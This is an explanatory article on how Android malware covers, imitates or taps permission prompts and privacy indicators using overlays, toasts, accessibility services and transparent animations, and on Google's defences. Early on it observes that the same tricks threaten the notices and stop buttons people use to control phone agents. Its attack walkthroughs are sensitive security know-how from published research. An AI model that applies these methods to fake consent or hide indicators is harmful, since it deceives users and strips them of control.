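# Protecting Android system indicators and permission prompts from overlays and accessibility abuse

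## How Android draws windows, delivers taps and asks for consent

Android is Google's operating system for phones and tablets, which makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi adapt for their own devices. It runs each app in a sandbox, where the app can do harmless things freely but needs the user's permission to access the camera, the microphone or the user's location. A permission prompt is a system window that asks the user to grant such access. A system indicator is a notice that Android itself draws to show that something is happening. The best known is the green dot that appears at the top of the screen while an app uses the camera.

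Permission prompts and system indicators share the screen with apps, and some apps can draw over other apps or operate them. Malicious apps use these abilities to cover a prompt or indicator, imitate it, trick someone into tapping it, or tap it themselves. The same problem now affects phone agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating apps, because the notices and stop buttons people use to control an agent have to appear on that screen too.

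### Windows, Z-order and taps

An Android app is a collection of screens called activities. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a window as the rectangular region in which an activity draws its content. Each activity has its own window, which usually fills the screen but can be smaller and float above others. Windows from several programs may therefore overlap, and their Z-order, or stacking order, determines which one a person sees in the overlapping area.

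Every window has a type that determines its layer in the stack, so apps can't freely choose where their windows go. One revision of the code from the Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's source and the rules for phone makers, puts a window that an app draws over other apps in layer 11, the keyboard in 13, the status bar in 15, the pull-down notification shade in 17 and the navigation bar in 24. Ordinary app screens are near the bottom. The numbers change between versions (that revision moved the status bar down from 17), but these five windows kept their order.

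A program called System UI draws the status bar, the strip at the top of the screen with the clock and the battery icon. The Android Open Source Project's *SystemUI* describes the program as "Everything you see in Android that's not an app", which is slightly too broad, since permission prompts come from elsewhere. System UI runs permanently in its own process, separate from the central system process. It also draws the notification shade, the menu that appears after a long press of the power button, and, where software has to supply them, the display's rounded corners, which matter for the camera dot.

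Android normally delivers a touch to the topmost window at that point, but an app can change this for its own windows. Android Developers' *WindowManager.LayoutParams*, Google's reference page for app developers, lists one setting that stops a window from ever receiving touches and another that lets touches outside a window's bounds go to the windows behind it. Both have good uses. A floating video player, for example, would be a nuisance if it blocked the whole app underneath. But these settings also mean that a user can see one app's window at a point on the screen while another app's window receives the tap there. Tapjacking, which means getting a user to tap a hidden or disguised control, depends on this kind of mismatch.

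### Ordinary overlays and accessibility overlays

An overlay is a window that one app draws over other apps. Facebook Messenger uses one for its chat bubble, and YouTube for a small player that keeps running while the user does something else. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which 35.4% of the 500 most popular apps on Google Play drew overlays, so Google could hardly remove them without breaking many popular apps.

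To draw an overlay, an app needs the "display over other apps" permission. On current phones, the user grants it by switching it on for that app in the system settings, which takes more effort than tapping Allow in a prompt. According to a security guide from Android Developers, users have had to grant the permission explicitly since Android 6, but Zhou and colleagues report that apps from Google Play still received it automatically until Android 7.

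Overlays drawn with this permission can't cover everything. Ogunwale's source-code change *Alert Windows behavioral changes*, which introduced the current type of overlay, placed it above the windows of other apps but below critical system windows. An ordinary overlay can therefore cover a banking app completely, but the status bar stays visible. Choe, Yu and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *(In)visible Privacy Indicator* that these overlays sat too low to hide the camera dot.

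Accessibility overlays sit higher because of what accessibility services are for. An accessibility service is an app component, meant to help disabled users, that can read the screen and perform taps in other apps. A screen reader for a blind person, for example, has to find the text and buttons in whatever app is open, speak them aloud, and press the button that the person picks. The service therefore receives events as the interface changes, and it can inspect the content of windows and act on them. A tap that the service makes, without a finger touching that spot, is called an injected tap.

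An accessibility service sometimes needs a window of its own. Svetoslav explains why in *APIs for an accessibility service to put interaction tracking overlays*. A service may need to cover the entire screen with a window, catch the user's touches there, interpret them, and then act on the app beneath. A normal window would prevent this, because Android lets a service inspect only windows that a sighted user could touch, and a touchable full-screen window would put the app out of reach. The accessibility overlay is a special type of window that does not count as an obstruction, so a service can cover the whole screen with it and still read and operate what lies underneath. A service can also use the overlay to highlight the item that currently has accessibility focus, according to the Android Open Source Project documentation.

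Only an accessibility service can place such a window. The user must consent to the service first, but there is no separate prompt for overlays. Turning on a screen reader therefore allows it to read the screen, tap and place the high window. A blind user may well need all three abilities, but together they are also nearly everything an app needs to fake consent. Google treats both accessibility access and the ordinary overlay permission as sensitive. The Android Open Source Project's Android 17 compatibility rules put both under restricted settings, which block users from granting certain powerful permissions to apps from outside trusted stores.

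### A camera request from the first call to the green dot

A video-calling app declares in its manifest, a file that describes the app to Android, that it may need to use the camera. This declaration alone doesn't give the app access. Since Android 6, according to the Android Open Source Project, users grant the riskier permissions while the app is running, rather than all at once at installation.

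The user taps the video button. The app finds that it does not have camera access and may first show its own page explaining what the access is for. Then it calls the system function that requests the permission. The call must come from an activity, so a background service with no screen cannot make it. This rule is meant to spare users requests that appear out of context.

Another program, the system component PermissionController, then opens the prompt. This component also handles permission grants and usage tracking, according to the Android Open Source Project's *PermissionController*. App makers cannot customise the prompt, according to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*. Phone makers can change its colours and fonts, but not its position or the rules for when it appears.

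The prompt's activity also sets a flag that hides other apps' overlays while the prompt is visible, as Zhou and colleagues show from the code. In *Added PRIVATE_FLAG_HIDE_NON_SYSTEM_OVERLAY_WINDOWS window flag*, Ogunwale tested an early form of that flag on the recent-apps screen and found that Facebook's chat bubble disappeared when the screen opened and came back when it closed. The description of that change covers ordinary overlays and toasts (short pop-up messages), but does not mention accessibility overlays.

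The prompt states the kind of access requested but not the reason, which Android's designers expect to be obvious already. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android permissions for system developers*, a prompt should let users confirm something they already expect, not present them with a new choice. For example, someone who has just pressed a video button expects a question about the camera. Android treats repeated refusals as a sign that the app is requesting more access than the user is willing to give, and it denies further requests without showing a prompt.

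Here the user taps Allow. Android records the grant and returns the result to the app. The camera is still off.

When the app does open the camera, the system checks the permission once more and enters the use in a record called app ops, which tracks the protected functions each app is using. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, System UI listens for new entries in that record. If the entry belongs to a non-system app and the phone's camera switch is on, System UI shows a camera icon at the top of the screen. The icon then shrinks to a dot, which stays while the use continues. Even a momentary use keeps the icon up for at least five seconds. A user who taps it can open a dialog with the name of the app, and for fifteen seconds after the camera stops, the dialog can still show which app used it last.

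The video app doesn't draw the dot or control whether it appears. Phone makers have little control either, because the Android 17 compatibility rules require the indicator on any phone with a camera whenever an app accesses live camera data, with exceptions for apps in certain system roles.

On the Pixel phones that Choe and colleagues tested, the dot stayed visible even when an accessibility overlay blacked out the status bar, so it does not simply lie in the status bar's layer. They attribute this to the flag for the display's rounded corners. Chen's change to the window code, *Try to fix rounded corner overlay issue*, shows that Android always puts the rounded-corner layer at the very top, whatever the window's type. The dot's best protection against being covered seems to be its place in this layer, which engineers built for cosmetic reasons.

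### What has to hold for a notice to work

The video call went as its designers intended because four things were true. The prompt and the dot were visible, with nothing covering them. They were authentic, meaning that Android drew them, not an app. The answer to the prompt came from the user. The user also understood that this app was requesting the camera. An indicator does not require an answer, so only visibility and authenticity apply to it. A prompt needs all four properties, and each can fail while the other three hold.

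Choe and colleagues hid the camera dot on Samsung's Galaxy S22 with a test app whose accessibility service laid a black bar over the top of the screen whenever the camera ran. On the version of Samsung's software that the phone then had, the corner flag did not keep the dot above the bar. Only visibility failed, since System UI was still drawing the genuine dot and the owner could have granted camera access personally, with full understanding, a week earlier. Samsung fixed the fault in its next release. People can also miss a dot that is not covered. The same researchers gave 22 people an unaltered Pixel 6 and three minutes with the camera app, and only 14 recognised the indicator afterwards. The group is small, and since the researchers recruited at a university and an IT company, the general public might well do worse.

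Authenticity fails if an app that already has camera access draws a copy of Android's permission prompt in its own window. The user can see the copy clearly, understand that it concerns this app and the camera, and tap "Don't allow" with a finger, but the app keeps its access because the question never reached PermissionController. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules for Android 12.1 require phone makers to provide exactly one implementation of the permission screens, but this doesn't prevent an app from drawing a lookalike in its own window.

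A malicious accessibility service can also answer a prompt in the user's place. Even when the real prompt is fully visible and the user has read it and is about to refuse, the service can press Allow first. But a person who cannot use a touchscreen may direct an accessibility service to press Allow, and that answer is the person's own. Consent depends on who made the decision, and a tap carries little evidence of that. Android itself skips the prompt in some cases. Once a user has granted an app one permission in a group, the app receives any other permission it requests from that group without a new prompt.

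Understanding is the hardest of the four to establish. A game might request camera access while the player is tapping quickly. The prompt is real and nothing covers it, but the player taps Allow while aiming at something in the game and could not say afterwards what the prompt was about. Zhou and colleagues found a related concern behind Android's protection of certain system windows from overlays. Another app can usually open these windows in a single step, so the user arrives with no context. According to the permissions guide for system developers, people often choose badly when a question comes at the wrong time, and the app that asks is responsible for good timing. That is reasonable for an honest video-calling app, but it also lets a malicious app choose when to ask.

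## Tricking a user into tapping a hidden permission prompt

In tapjacking, the user taps a genuine control that is hidden or disguised. The control belongs to Android or to another app and responds as it would to any tap. According to *ClickShield* (Possemato, Lanzi and colleagues, 2018), every such attack requires that the tap reach the target app and that the user not understand what it will do there. When the target is a permission prompt, the prompt and the tap are both real, but Android records a decision that the user never made.

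A phishing overlay receives the user's input itself, so it calls for a different defence. For example, a fake login page drawn over a banking app collects the password, while the bank's own window receives nothing. *Scan-and-Pay on Android is Dangerous* (2019) describes an overlay attack that diverted payments to the attacker's wallet. Filtering suspicious touches in the target app would not have helped, because the overlay let no touches through.

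Malware can inject taps itself, without tricking the user, only if it already has accessibility access. Tapjacking is one way to get that access.

### Covering a button or covering its context

The Android Developers site distinguishes two variants of this attack. In full occlusion, the overlay covers the spot the user taps, while in partial occlusion it leaves that spot clear and covers something else in the target window. The names can be misleading because an overlay no larger than a button can cause full occlusion, while one that covers nearly the whole screen may count as partial.

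Malware has used full occlusion on real phones. *Android Toast Overlay Attack* (2017), from the Unit 42 research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a sample that showed an "Installation is complete" message with a Continue button. The message was an overlay covering Android's screen for making an app a device administrator, a role that allowed the app to lock or wipe the phone. The overlay let touches pass through, so a user who tapped Continue pressed the Activate button underneath.

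Partial occlusion can involve changing only a few pixels in a price. In the extreme case, called context hiding, the overlay covers everything except the button. Users rely on the surrounding text to know what an OK button does, so a malicious app can leave the real button visible and surround it with a different question. The user may think they are dismissing a message from a game when they are turning on an accessibility service.

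An app without the overlay permission can still cause partial occlusion by opening a screen of the target app and then placing its own activity in front. The Android Developers site calls this an activity sandwich.

### The obscured-touch flag

Android's first defence let the target app reject suspicious touches. Android attaches a record to each touch it delivers, with details such as the touch's position. If the touch passed through another app's window on the way, Android also sets the obscured-touch flag in that record. The receiving app can check the flag and then ignore the tap or ask the user again. Alternatively, its developer can turn on touch filtering for a button, and Android then discards obscured touches before they reach the button. *In pursuit of a secure UI* (Bove and Kalysch, 2019) dates touch filtering to Android 2.3.

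Touch filtering is off by default, and few developers used it, since they must turn it on for each element separately. Bove and Kalysch cite a study of 263,623 Google Play apps in which only 369 used it. Touch filtering also clashes with harmless apps such as Twilight, which tints the whole screen with a permanent overlay to help people sleep. Every tap passes through that overlay, so a protected button stops working. Android gives no explanation by default, and the user may well conclude that the app with the button is broken.

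Google protected some of its own controls. In Android 5, it turned on touch filtering for the OK button that confirms an accessibility service. A year later, it switched to checking the flag and warning the user about the overlay.

Yair Amit of the security company Skycure found a way around this. According to Help Net Security's *Almost all Android users vulnerable to Accessibility Clickjacking attacks*, he got the idea from a hotel door that blocked his view of the hallway except through the peephole. An overlay with a hole where the user would tap could hide the rest of the dialog without triggering the flag, because Android set the flag only if something covered the exact point of the tap. In the Android Open Source Project's *Add new MotionEvent flag for partially obscured windows*, an engineer explains that Android had adopted this narrow rule because overlapping windows had become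 so common, and concedes that it meant an attacker could cover a dialog's text and make a dangerous operation look harmless.

Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues (2017) argue in *Cloak and Dagger* that a stricter check of the OK button would not have been enough. Even if Android set the flag whenever an overlay covered any part of the button, an attacker could leave the whole button visible and hide the text that explains it. The flag would not detect this because it records the path of the touch, not whether the user understands what the button does.

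The engineer's change added a second flag, which Android sets if another window covers any part of the target window, so it does detect context hiding. The official documentation had described the first flag the same way, but incorrectly. *Cloak & Dagger*, a set of conference slides by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues (2017), quotes a comment from the second flag's source code: "Unlike FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED, this is actually true." Google at first reserved the second flag for system dialogs. It became available to all apps in Android 10, according to Android Developers' *Class android.view.MotionEvent*, but each app has to check it. A chat bubble over one corner of the window is enough to set the flag, so an app that rejected every flagged tap would annoy many users who were not under attack.

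### From the overlay permission to accessibility access

Fratantonio and colleagues tested their attacks on a Nexus 5 phone with Android 6.0.1. They assumed that the victim had installed a malicious app from Google Play. At the time, apps from the store received the overlay permission automatically, apparently because Google did not want an extra prompt to disrupt popular apps like Facebook. The researchers also submitted an app that requested both overlay and accessibility access and contained an undisguised function for downloading and running arbitrary code, and Google approved it within hours.

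The user still had to turn on the app's accessibility service, which took three taps in the system settings. The researchers disguised their app as a tutorial and drew its pages over those settings.

| What the user sees | What the user taps | Window that receives the tap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tutorial page | "Start Tutorial" | List of accessibility services in Settings | The page for the malicious app's service opens |
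| Second tutorial page | "Next" | That service's page in Settings | The on/off switch moves, and Android asks for confirmation |
| Last tutorial page | "OK" | Android's confirmation dialog | The service gains accessibility access |
| A short video | Nothing | Settings and the app installer receive injected taps | A second malicious app gains full permissions |

The OK button on the last page was Android's real button, showing through a gap in the overlay. Because nothing covered the button, Android did not set the obscured-touch flag. Taps outside the gap hit the overlay instead of the settings underneath.

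Earlier attacks with several steps had been unreliable because the malicious app could not detect when to show the next page. Android never gives the same tap to both an overlay and the window below, and it withholds from an overlay the position of any tap that lands in another app. The researchers used this protection to identify the tap they wanted, because their app received the position of every tap except one that went through the gap. With this technique, which they call context-aware clickjacking, the three taps did not have to be consecutive.

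While the video played, the new accessibility service allowed installation from outside the store, installed the second app, gave it every permission and made it a device administrator. The switches for individual permissions checked the obscured-touch flag, but Android did not set that flag for injected taps, so the taps went through even with a video covering the whole screen. The service also cleared the list of recent apps before the video ended.

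### Control of what the user sees and what the phone receives

The user would probably have noticed an attack that used only one of the two permissions. An app that can only draw overlays can change what the user sees but can't operate the phone to match, so the deception soon fails. An app with only accessibility access can operate the phone, but the user can watch it happening. An app with both can read the screen, follow what the user does, inject taps and draw whatever the user expects to see next.

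The researchers' attack on the Facebook app used the combination to improve on ordinary phishing. A phishing overlay can collect a password, but once it closes, the user is still logged out and may wonder why. The researchers' app copied the stolen password into the real login page and injected a tap on the login button, so the user was logged in as usual.

The user study had twenty participants, from doctoral students to administrative staff, all recruited at the host institution. As a cover story, the researchers told them the study was testing whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each participant went through the tutorial twice and logged in to Facebook twice, once under attack and once not, in random order. The overlay permission was already on, as it would be for an app from Google Play.

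None of the 20 participants noticed the tapjacking or the hidden installation. A few reported differences in the video's sound, picture or length, but their reports were unrelated to which run contained the attack. In the Facebook test, two people saw glitches caused by bugs in the prototype, but neither suspected an attack. Even after the researchers told participants that the first app was malicious and let them inspect the phone, nobody worked out what had happened. One participant found the second app, named "Google Parental Control", but thought it was part of the system. Only two participants knew what the overlay permission allowed, and only five could correctly describe an accessibility service.

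The participants followed instructions on a borrowed phone, so the study can't show how many people would complete such a tutorial on their own. It is better evidence that users can't spot the attack, because the participants also had a run without the attack for comparison and were asked directly about differences.

### Google's response and the later fixes

The researchers began reporting the problems on 22 August 2016. According to their slides, Google first marked the accessibility findings as working as intended, raised them to high severity in October, and decided in November not to fix them because limiting accessibility services would make phones unusable. In May 2017 it promised to update the documentation instead. By late July it had removed a note stating that accessibility events did not contain passwords. Tapjacking generally did not qualify for a reward under Google's bug programme.

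After wide press coverage, Google announced that Play Protect, its malware scanner, would detect and block such apps, and that Android 8 would add further protections. Scanning for apps with both the overlay and accessibility permissions looked feasible, since only 17 of 4,455 popular apps used both. But the researchers showed that an attacker could use two apps, where the first had only the overlay permission and tricked the user into installing a second that requested only accessibility access.

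The more robust fix was to hide overlays while a sensitive system screen is open. Sources disagree about which version first did this for the accessibility settings, but Android 8 is the safer answer. Possemato and colleagues credit Android 7.1.2. However, the *Cloak & Dagger* project website describes the fix in that version as partial because it covered ordinary permissions but not overlay or accessibility access, and the researchers could still carry out their attacks on 7.1.2 with the July 2017 updates. *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* (Kalysch, Bove and Müller, 2018) also lists 7.1.2 as vulnerable and reports that Android 8 hid overlays during the last step of turning on an accessibility service.

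Other apps remained exposed to tapjacking on Android 8.0. Possemato and colleagues could still use it on Google Play, where two taps were enough to install and open an app of the attacker's choice. One tap was enough to make Gmail or WhatsApp send a message the attacker had prepared. The researchers notified Google about the Play problem in August 2017, and they suspect Google held off on a fix for fear of breaking screen-tinting apps, which have at least tens of millions of users.

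ClickShield, a proposed defense, works without banning overlays. When the user taps a sensitive button, it compares the picture on the screen with what the target app would have shown without overlays, and looks for changes that could mislead. For example, it allows a uniform red tint but flags a covered warning. ClickShield detected all the attacks in a benchmark of 104 harmless and malicious cases, but it requires changes to Android itself. Since version 12, Android has taken a simpler approach. It lets ordinary apps hide overlays above their own windows, and it blocks many touches that pass through another app's window, even if the receiving app has not asked for this.

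### Toasts, which needed no permission

Bove and Kalysch trace tapjacking with toasts, Android's short pop-up messages, to a 2011 demonstration. A toast could contain pictures and buttons, let touches pass to the window below, and appear over other apps without any permission.

In 2017 Unit 42 showed that an app could use toast windows to launch the Cloak and Dagger attacks without the overlay permission. Android normally checked for that permission before letting an app draw over others, but it skipped this check for toasts. An app from any source could therefore cover the screen with a toast and trick the user into turning on its accessibility service. Every version before Android 8 had the flaw.

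Android 7.1 made the attack harder by limiting how long a toast could stay on screen and allowing each app only one at a time. Unit 42 avoided the time limit by showing toasts repeatedly, but the app could no longer tell whether the user had tapped the right spot, so an attack with several steps was less likely to succeed. Fratantonio and colleagues had also adapted their attacks to toasts, but considered the overlay permission necessary again on 7.1.2. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 30 May 2017, and Google released a patch on 5 September.

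According to Android Developers, malicious apps could still misuse toasts from the background until Android 12, in some cases by queuing them while the app was open. Tapjacking can also work without overlays or toasts. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) used animations, and all 20 participants missed at least one variant of the attack.

### The Erlangen follow-up

Kalysch, Bove and Müller rebuilt several earlier attacks and tested them on Android 6.0 to 8.1. Android 8 had closed a hole described in *Cloak and Dagger*, in which an app could lay invisible overlays over the keyboard and work out each key the user typed from the pattern of obscured-touch flags it received. Tapjacking overlays still worked against ordinary apps on Android 8. The system now showed a notification when an app drew over others, but this helped only if the user noticed it.

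The researchers also found a gap created by picture-in-picture, a feature introduced in Android 8 that keeps a video playing in a small floating window. Android did not treat this window as an overlay, so it could still cover part of a permission prompt after the overlays had gone.

Most of the study was about what a malicious accessibility service can do once it is on. Of 1,100 popular apps from Google Play, 803 had a login, and the researchers tried to capture the credentials by reading accessibility events, recording the screen and substituting a malicious keyboard. Of these logins, 99.25% were vulnerable to at least one method. This figure assumes the attacker already has accessibility access, so it doesn't measure how often tapjacking succeeds.

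Kalysch and colleagues sent Google seven reports between December 2017 and March 2018, and Google declined to fix three of the problems. One was the wording of the dialog that confirms an accessibility service. For TalkBack, Google's screen reader, the dialog warned that the service could observe typed text, including passwords. It gave no such warning for the researchers' own service, which could collect the same information by another route. Once overlays could no longer cover the dialog, the researchers knew of no way to gain accessibility access on Android 8 except to persuade the user to grant it. The missing warning made that easier, because even a user who read the whole dialog would not learn from it that the service could collect passwords.

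## Blocking touches through overlays and keeping overlays off system screens

Before Android 12, protection from tapjacking was mostly up to the app that received the tap, which had to check the obscured-touch flag. Android 12 discards many taps that pass through another app's window, even if the receiving app has not asked for this, and lets any app hide overlays over its own screens. Hiding an overlay lets the user see what a tap will do, while blocking the touch only discards the tap and leaves the overlay in place.

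### Which touches Android blocks

An untrusted touch reaches an app's window after passing through another app's window that Android does not trust. Windows normally keep the touches that land on them, so this happens only when an app has set its window to let touches through. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, Android 12 blocks these touches by default if the upper window obscures the app below in an unsafe way. The rule covers every app on the phone, including apps written for earlier versions, according to Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)*.

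Android's input dispatcher, which delivers touches, also controls whether they go through. According to Rufino's *Block untrusted touches in InputDispatcher*, it checks each window stacked above the one due to receive the touch. Depending on its type, a window lets touches pass freely, blocks them, or lets them pass only if it is transparent enough. A single visible window of the blocking type stops the touch if it belongs to a different app from the window below. Android then logs a message for developers naming the app that was in the way, while the user sees only a button that doesn't respond.

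Several kinds of window are exempt from touch blocking, according to a comment in Android's source code (in a copy hosted by the e Foundation, the organisation behind the Android-based system /e/OS). Touches can pass through an app's own windows to that same app, since an app has little to gain from tricking people into tapping its own buttons. They can also pass through windows that are invisible or completely transparent, since these hide nothing. Finally, Android treats certain types of window as trusted whatever they look like, including the keyboard, the assistant's windows and accessibility overlays.

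Untrusted-touch blocking doesn't block touches that pass through an accessibility overlay, whether the overlay belongs to a screen reader or to malware. This exemption probably weakens protection less than it seems to, because a malicious service that can place such an overlay can also inject taps, so it doesn't need to trick the user into tapping a particular spot.

### The opacity limit

Android doesn't trust ordinary overlays, but it lets touches through them if their opacity is 0.8 or less. Opacity runs from 0 (completely transparent) to 1 (completely opaque), so at 0.8 the picture underneath still comes through at a fifth of its normal strength. Apps that tint the whole screen can keep working as long as the tint stays within this limit.

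Android Developers' *Tapjacking*, Google's guide for app makers on the attack, justifies the leniency by noting that users have to grant the overlay permission themselves. That is a weak reason if users don't know what they are granting, and hardly any participants in Fratantonio and colleagues' study knew.

An app could try to get around the limit by stacking several translucent overlays, each of which would pass alone. Android therefore calculates a combined opacity for all of one app's overlays at the point of the touch. For two overlays with opacities a and b, the rule is:

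combined opacity = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first overlay, with opacity a, lets through 1 − a of the picture below it, and the second, with opacity b, lets through 1 − b of what remains. Two overlays at 0.5 let through 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the picture, so their combined opacity is 0.75 and Android allows the touch. Two overlays at 0.6 let through 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so their combined opacity is 0.84 and Android blocks the touch. A third overlay would add another factor to the multiplication, and the order of the windows makes no difference.

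The opacity in the formula is a single value that the app sets for the whole window, and Android does not check what the window shows at the point of the touch. A window that draws a thin ring near the edge of the screen and leaves the rest empty can therefore count as fully opaque everywhere. Android also applies the formula to one app at a time, and the source comment has no rule for adding up overlays from different apps.

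The limit also doesn't protect against partial occlusion, because the tap never passes through the overlay. Android Developers states that Android has no default protection against this.

### A concession to existing overlay apps

The new rule broke some harmless apps. An overlay that let touches through but exceeded the opacity limit now made part of the screen unresponsive. Rufino writes in *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE* that the Android team had expected some breakage and saw it during the preview releases. The team contacted developers, some of whom fixed their apps. But the problem turned out to be more widespread, and a phone maker escalated it, reporting that it was affected more severely.

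When an app adds an ordinary overlay that is set to let touches through and has an opacity above the limit, Android now lowers the opacity to 0.8. Touches then pass through again without any change to the app. Rufino tested this with one affected app by checking that touches worked again at the top of the screen.

The fix depends on an opacity of exactly 0.8 counting as safe. The source comment allows touches at that opacity, so Google's tapjacking guide is slightly wrong to describe them as blocked at 0.8 or more.

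Under the original rule, a single opaque overlay above a permission button would have stopped the tap from reaching the button. With the cap, the tap goes through, and the user has to rely on seeing the button and its text faintly through the overlay. Neither Rufino's change nor Google's guidance cites a test of whether people notice a dialog at a fifth of its normal strength. A busy picture on top could well hide it.

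Android still blocks touches through two stacked overlays that it has capped at 0.8, because their combined opacity is 0.96, well over the limit. Rufino acknowledged that harmless apps with overlapping windows could therefore still lose touches, but found none that did among those he checked.

### Hiding overlays altogether

The system flag that hides other apps' overlays is a stronger defence for permission prompts. It also prevents partial occlusion, because a hidden overlay can't cover the dialog's text or its button.

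Since Android 12, ordinary apps can also ask the system to hide overlays on their own screens. The Android Open Source Project describes this as a defence against attacks like *Cloak and Dagger* and suggests it for banking apps. According to the project's code, the request has no effect unless the app declares a permission in its manifest. *MASTG-DEMO-0105*, an example from the mobile app testing guide by the security organisation OWASP, contrasts this with touch filtering, which developers apply to individual buttons. Hiding overlays protects a whole screen at once, so developers have less to remember.

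According to Android Open Source Project code, certain system components can draw overlays that stay visible even when a window is set to hide overlays, but third-party apps are not allowed to do this. Android 12 also stopped automatically granting the overlay permission to apps that phone makers preinstall, although system apps still receive it automatically.

The two approaches protect different properties of a prompt:

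| Defence | What happens to an ordinary overlay | Property protected | Effect on accessibility overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted-touch blocking | It stays on screen, but touches through it fail if it is too opaque | The answer comes from the user | None, because Android trusts them |
| System flag on a system window | It disappears while the window is open | Visibility, and with it the user's control of the answer | None, because the flag does not cover them |
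| Hiding requested by an ordinary app | It disappears while the app's screen is open | The same properties, for that app's own screens | None, for the same reason |

In the Android Open Source Project code, the flag hides toasts and any window that needs the "display over other apps" permission. It does not hide accessibility overlays, because they depend on accessibility access instead.

None of these defences protects authenticity, since an app can still draw a fake prompt in its own window. They help users understand a prompt only indirectly, by keeping the whole dialog visible, and a user may still tap Allow without reading it.

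### OverlayChecker and the choice of windows

Although hiding overlays works well, Android doesn't do it over every system screen. Zhou and colleagues explain that the home screen, the settings and the built-in email and messaging apps are all system apps that people use constantly, so a chat bubble would hardly ever be visible. Developers therefore have to choose which windows to set the flag on.

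Google's public guidance mentioned only three kinds of window: those that grant a permission, those that approve an app's installation, and those that show a persistent sensor icon or a similar privacy notice. The researchers compared this guidance with ten known overlay vulnerabilities in Android's system apps and found that it covered three. The other seven included vulnerabilities in the dialogs for pairing a Bluetooth device and choosing the default payment app.

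To work out what rule Google's developers might be following in practice, the researchers collected 66 windows in official Android that already had the flag. Four volunteers with experience in Android development or research spent about 30 hours each studying them. They concluded that a window needs protection if it meets three conditions:

- Another app can open the window in one step, so the user arrives without any context.
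- The window can perform a sensitive operation, such as giving a Bluetooth device access to the phone book.
- Once the window is open, a single action by the user is enough to trigger that operation.

The page for adding a Wi-Fi network by hand doesn't qualify because the user has to reach it through another page, type a network name, choose a security level and press Save. An attacker would have to disguise all of these steps.

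The last condition looks optimistic, because the fake tutorial in *Cloak and Dagger* led people through three disguised taps without their noticing. Zhou and colleagues argue that every extra step gives the user another chance to become suspicious, and note that phone makers such as Xiaomi treat attacks that need more than two user actions as a negligible risk. That may be an accurate account of industry practice, but it may still underestimate a patient attacker.

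The rule fitted all 27 windows that Google protected in Android 10 and 60 of the 66 in Android 13. This is limited evidence for the rule, because the researchers had derived it from largely the same windows. The six exceptions handled files with sensitive content, such as bug reports, which the researchers' definition of a sensitive operation did not cover.

Their tool, OverlayChecker, applies the rule automatically. It analyses the compiled code of system apps, finds windows that meet all three conditions, and reports those without the flag. The researchers then built test apps to check whether an overlay could exploit each window. They examined eight commercial systems: Google's Android 10, 11, 12 and 13, and Samsung's, Vivo's, Xiaomi's and Honor's versions of Android 12.

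The researchers found 49 unprotected windows, 10 in Google's Android 12 and 39 in the other makers' systems. When the paper appeared, the makers had confirmed 15 of them: eight at Vivo, four at Samsung and three at Google. The findings had led to five CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Three of these concerned Google's system and were rated high severity. The researchers were still reporting their results, so the makers had not necessarily rejected the other 34.

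One of the unprotected windows was the warning Android shows, with an "Open anyway" button, when a user opens an app that Google's malware scanner has flagged as harmful. On a Pixel 6, the researchers used one app to launch a second app that the scanner had flagged, then immediately covered the warning with an overlay. A user who tapped what looked like a harmless button would have opened the flagged app. On Vivo's phones, an overlay could lead the user through several Bluetooth prompts in a row, after which the attacker's device could read contacts and text messages. On Samsung's and Vivo's phones, overlays could also cover the dialog for unblocking the camera and microphone, tricking someone who had switched both off into allowing them again.

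### Why gaps keep appearing

The flag is off unless a developer turns it on. A window without it still works normally, so ordinary testing won't reveal the omission. It is usually found only when someone attacks the window or looks for the mistake.

Google reduced the number of unprotected windows with each release. OverlayChecker found 27 in Android 10, 16 in Android 11, 10 in Android 12 and 7 in Android 13. But Android 11 and 12 also introduced new windows that lacked protection.

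Phone makers add their own screens to Android and also inherit the ones Google left unprotected. All 10 unprotected windows in official Android 12 were also unprotected in the four makers' versions. Google's fixes can also reach those versions late. Samsung's Android 12 still had an exposed dialog for turning on Wi-Fi, although Google had already protected it in its own version.

The same work has to be done again for devices other than phones. Android Open Source Project's *Prevent clickjacking attacks* added the flag to a settings screen because an overlay could trick users into enabling an accessibility service there. Android 8 had made this attack much harder on phones. Android Open Source Project's *Add HIDE_OVERLAY_WINDOWS* fixed a screen in Android for cars that was built on a protected phone screen but lacked the permission it needed to hide overlays.

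OverlayChecker makes these omissions easier to find, but it can't analyse sensitive operations in native code, the lower-level code that parts of Android use. It also misses windows that are dangerous because of the files they handle. The researchers report no false alarms, but they counted a result as correct if the window fitted their own rule and lacked the flag, so makers could still disagree about whether a particular window matters.

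### TapTrap and the transparent prompt

Untrusted-touch blocking and the system flag both deal with windows that lie on top of the target. Beer and colleagues found an attack, TapTrap, that places no window over the target. The permission prompt is the topmost window, but the user can't see it.

Android usually plays a short animation when one screen opens another, and the app that opens the new screen can choose the animation. A malicious app can open a permission prompt with an animation that keeps the prompt almost completely transparent. The user still sees the app underneath, but the prompt is already in front and receives the taps. The malicious app needs no permission to do this.

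TapTrap reverses the layers of an overlay attack, in which a false picture covers the real control and lets taps pass through to it. The real control is now on top, and the false picture shows through from below. Android's checks therefore find no other window in the path of the touch, and the flag that hides overlays has no overlay to hide. The user taps a genuine prompt without having seen its question or made a decision.

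Beer and colleagues built a game in which players collect points by tapping small bugs. The game secretly opened another screen and placed the bugs where the player's taps would press buttons they couldn't see. The attack could get camera access for an app, or open a browser and give a website access to the camera. It could also lead a user to approve wiping the phone.

Android's engineers had considered animations when they designed untrusted-touch blocking. In *Use opacity rule for animating windows*, Rufino explains that a screen that is fading out should let touches through early, so the user can use the new screen before the animation finishes. The change therefore applied the 0.8 opacity limit to animated windows too. Rufino considered this safe because Android either controlled the animation or limited its length if an app supplied it.

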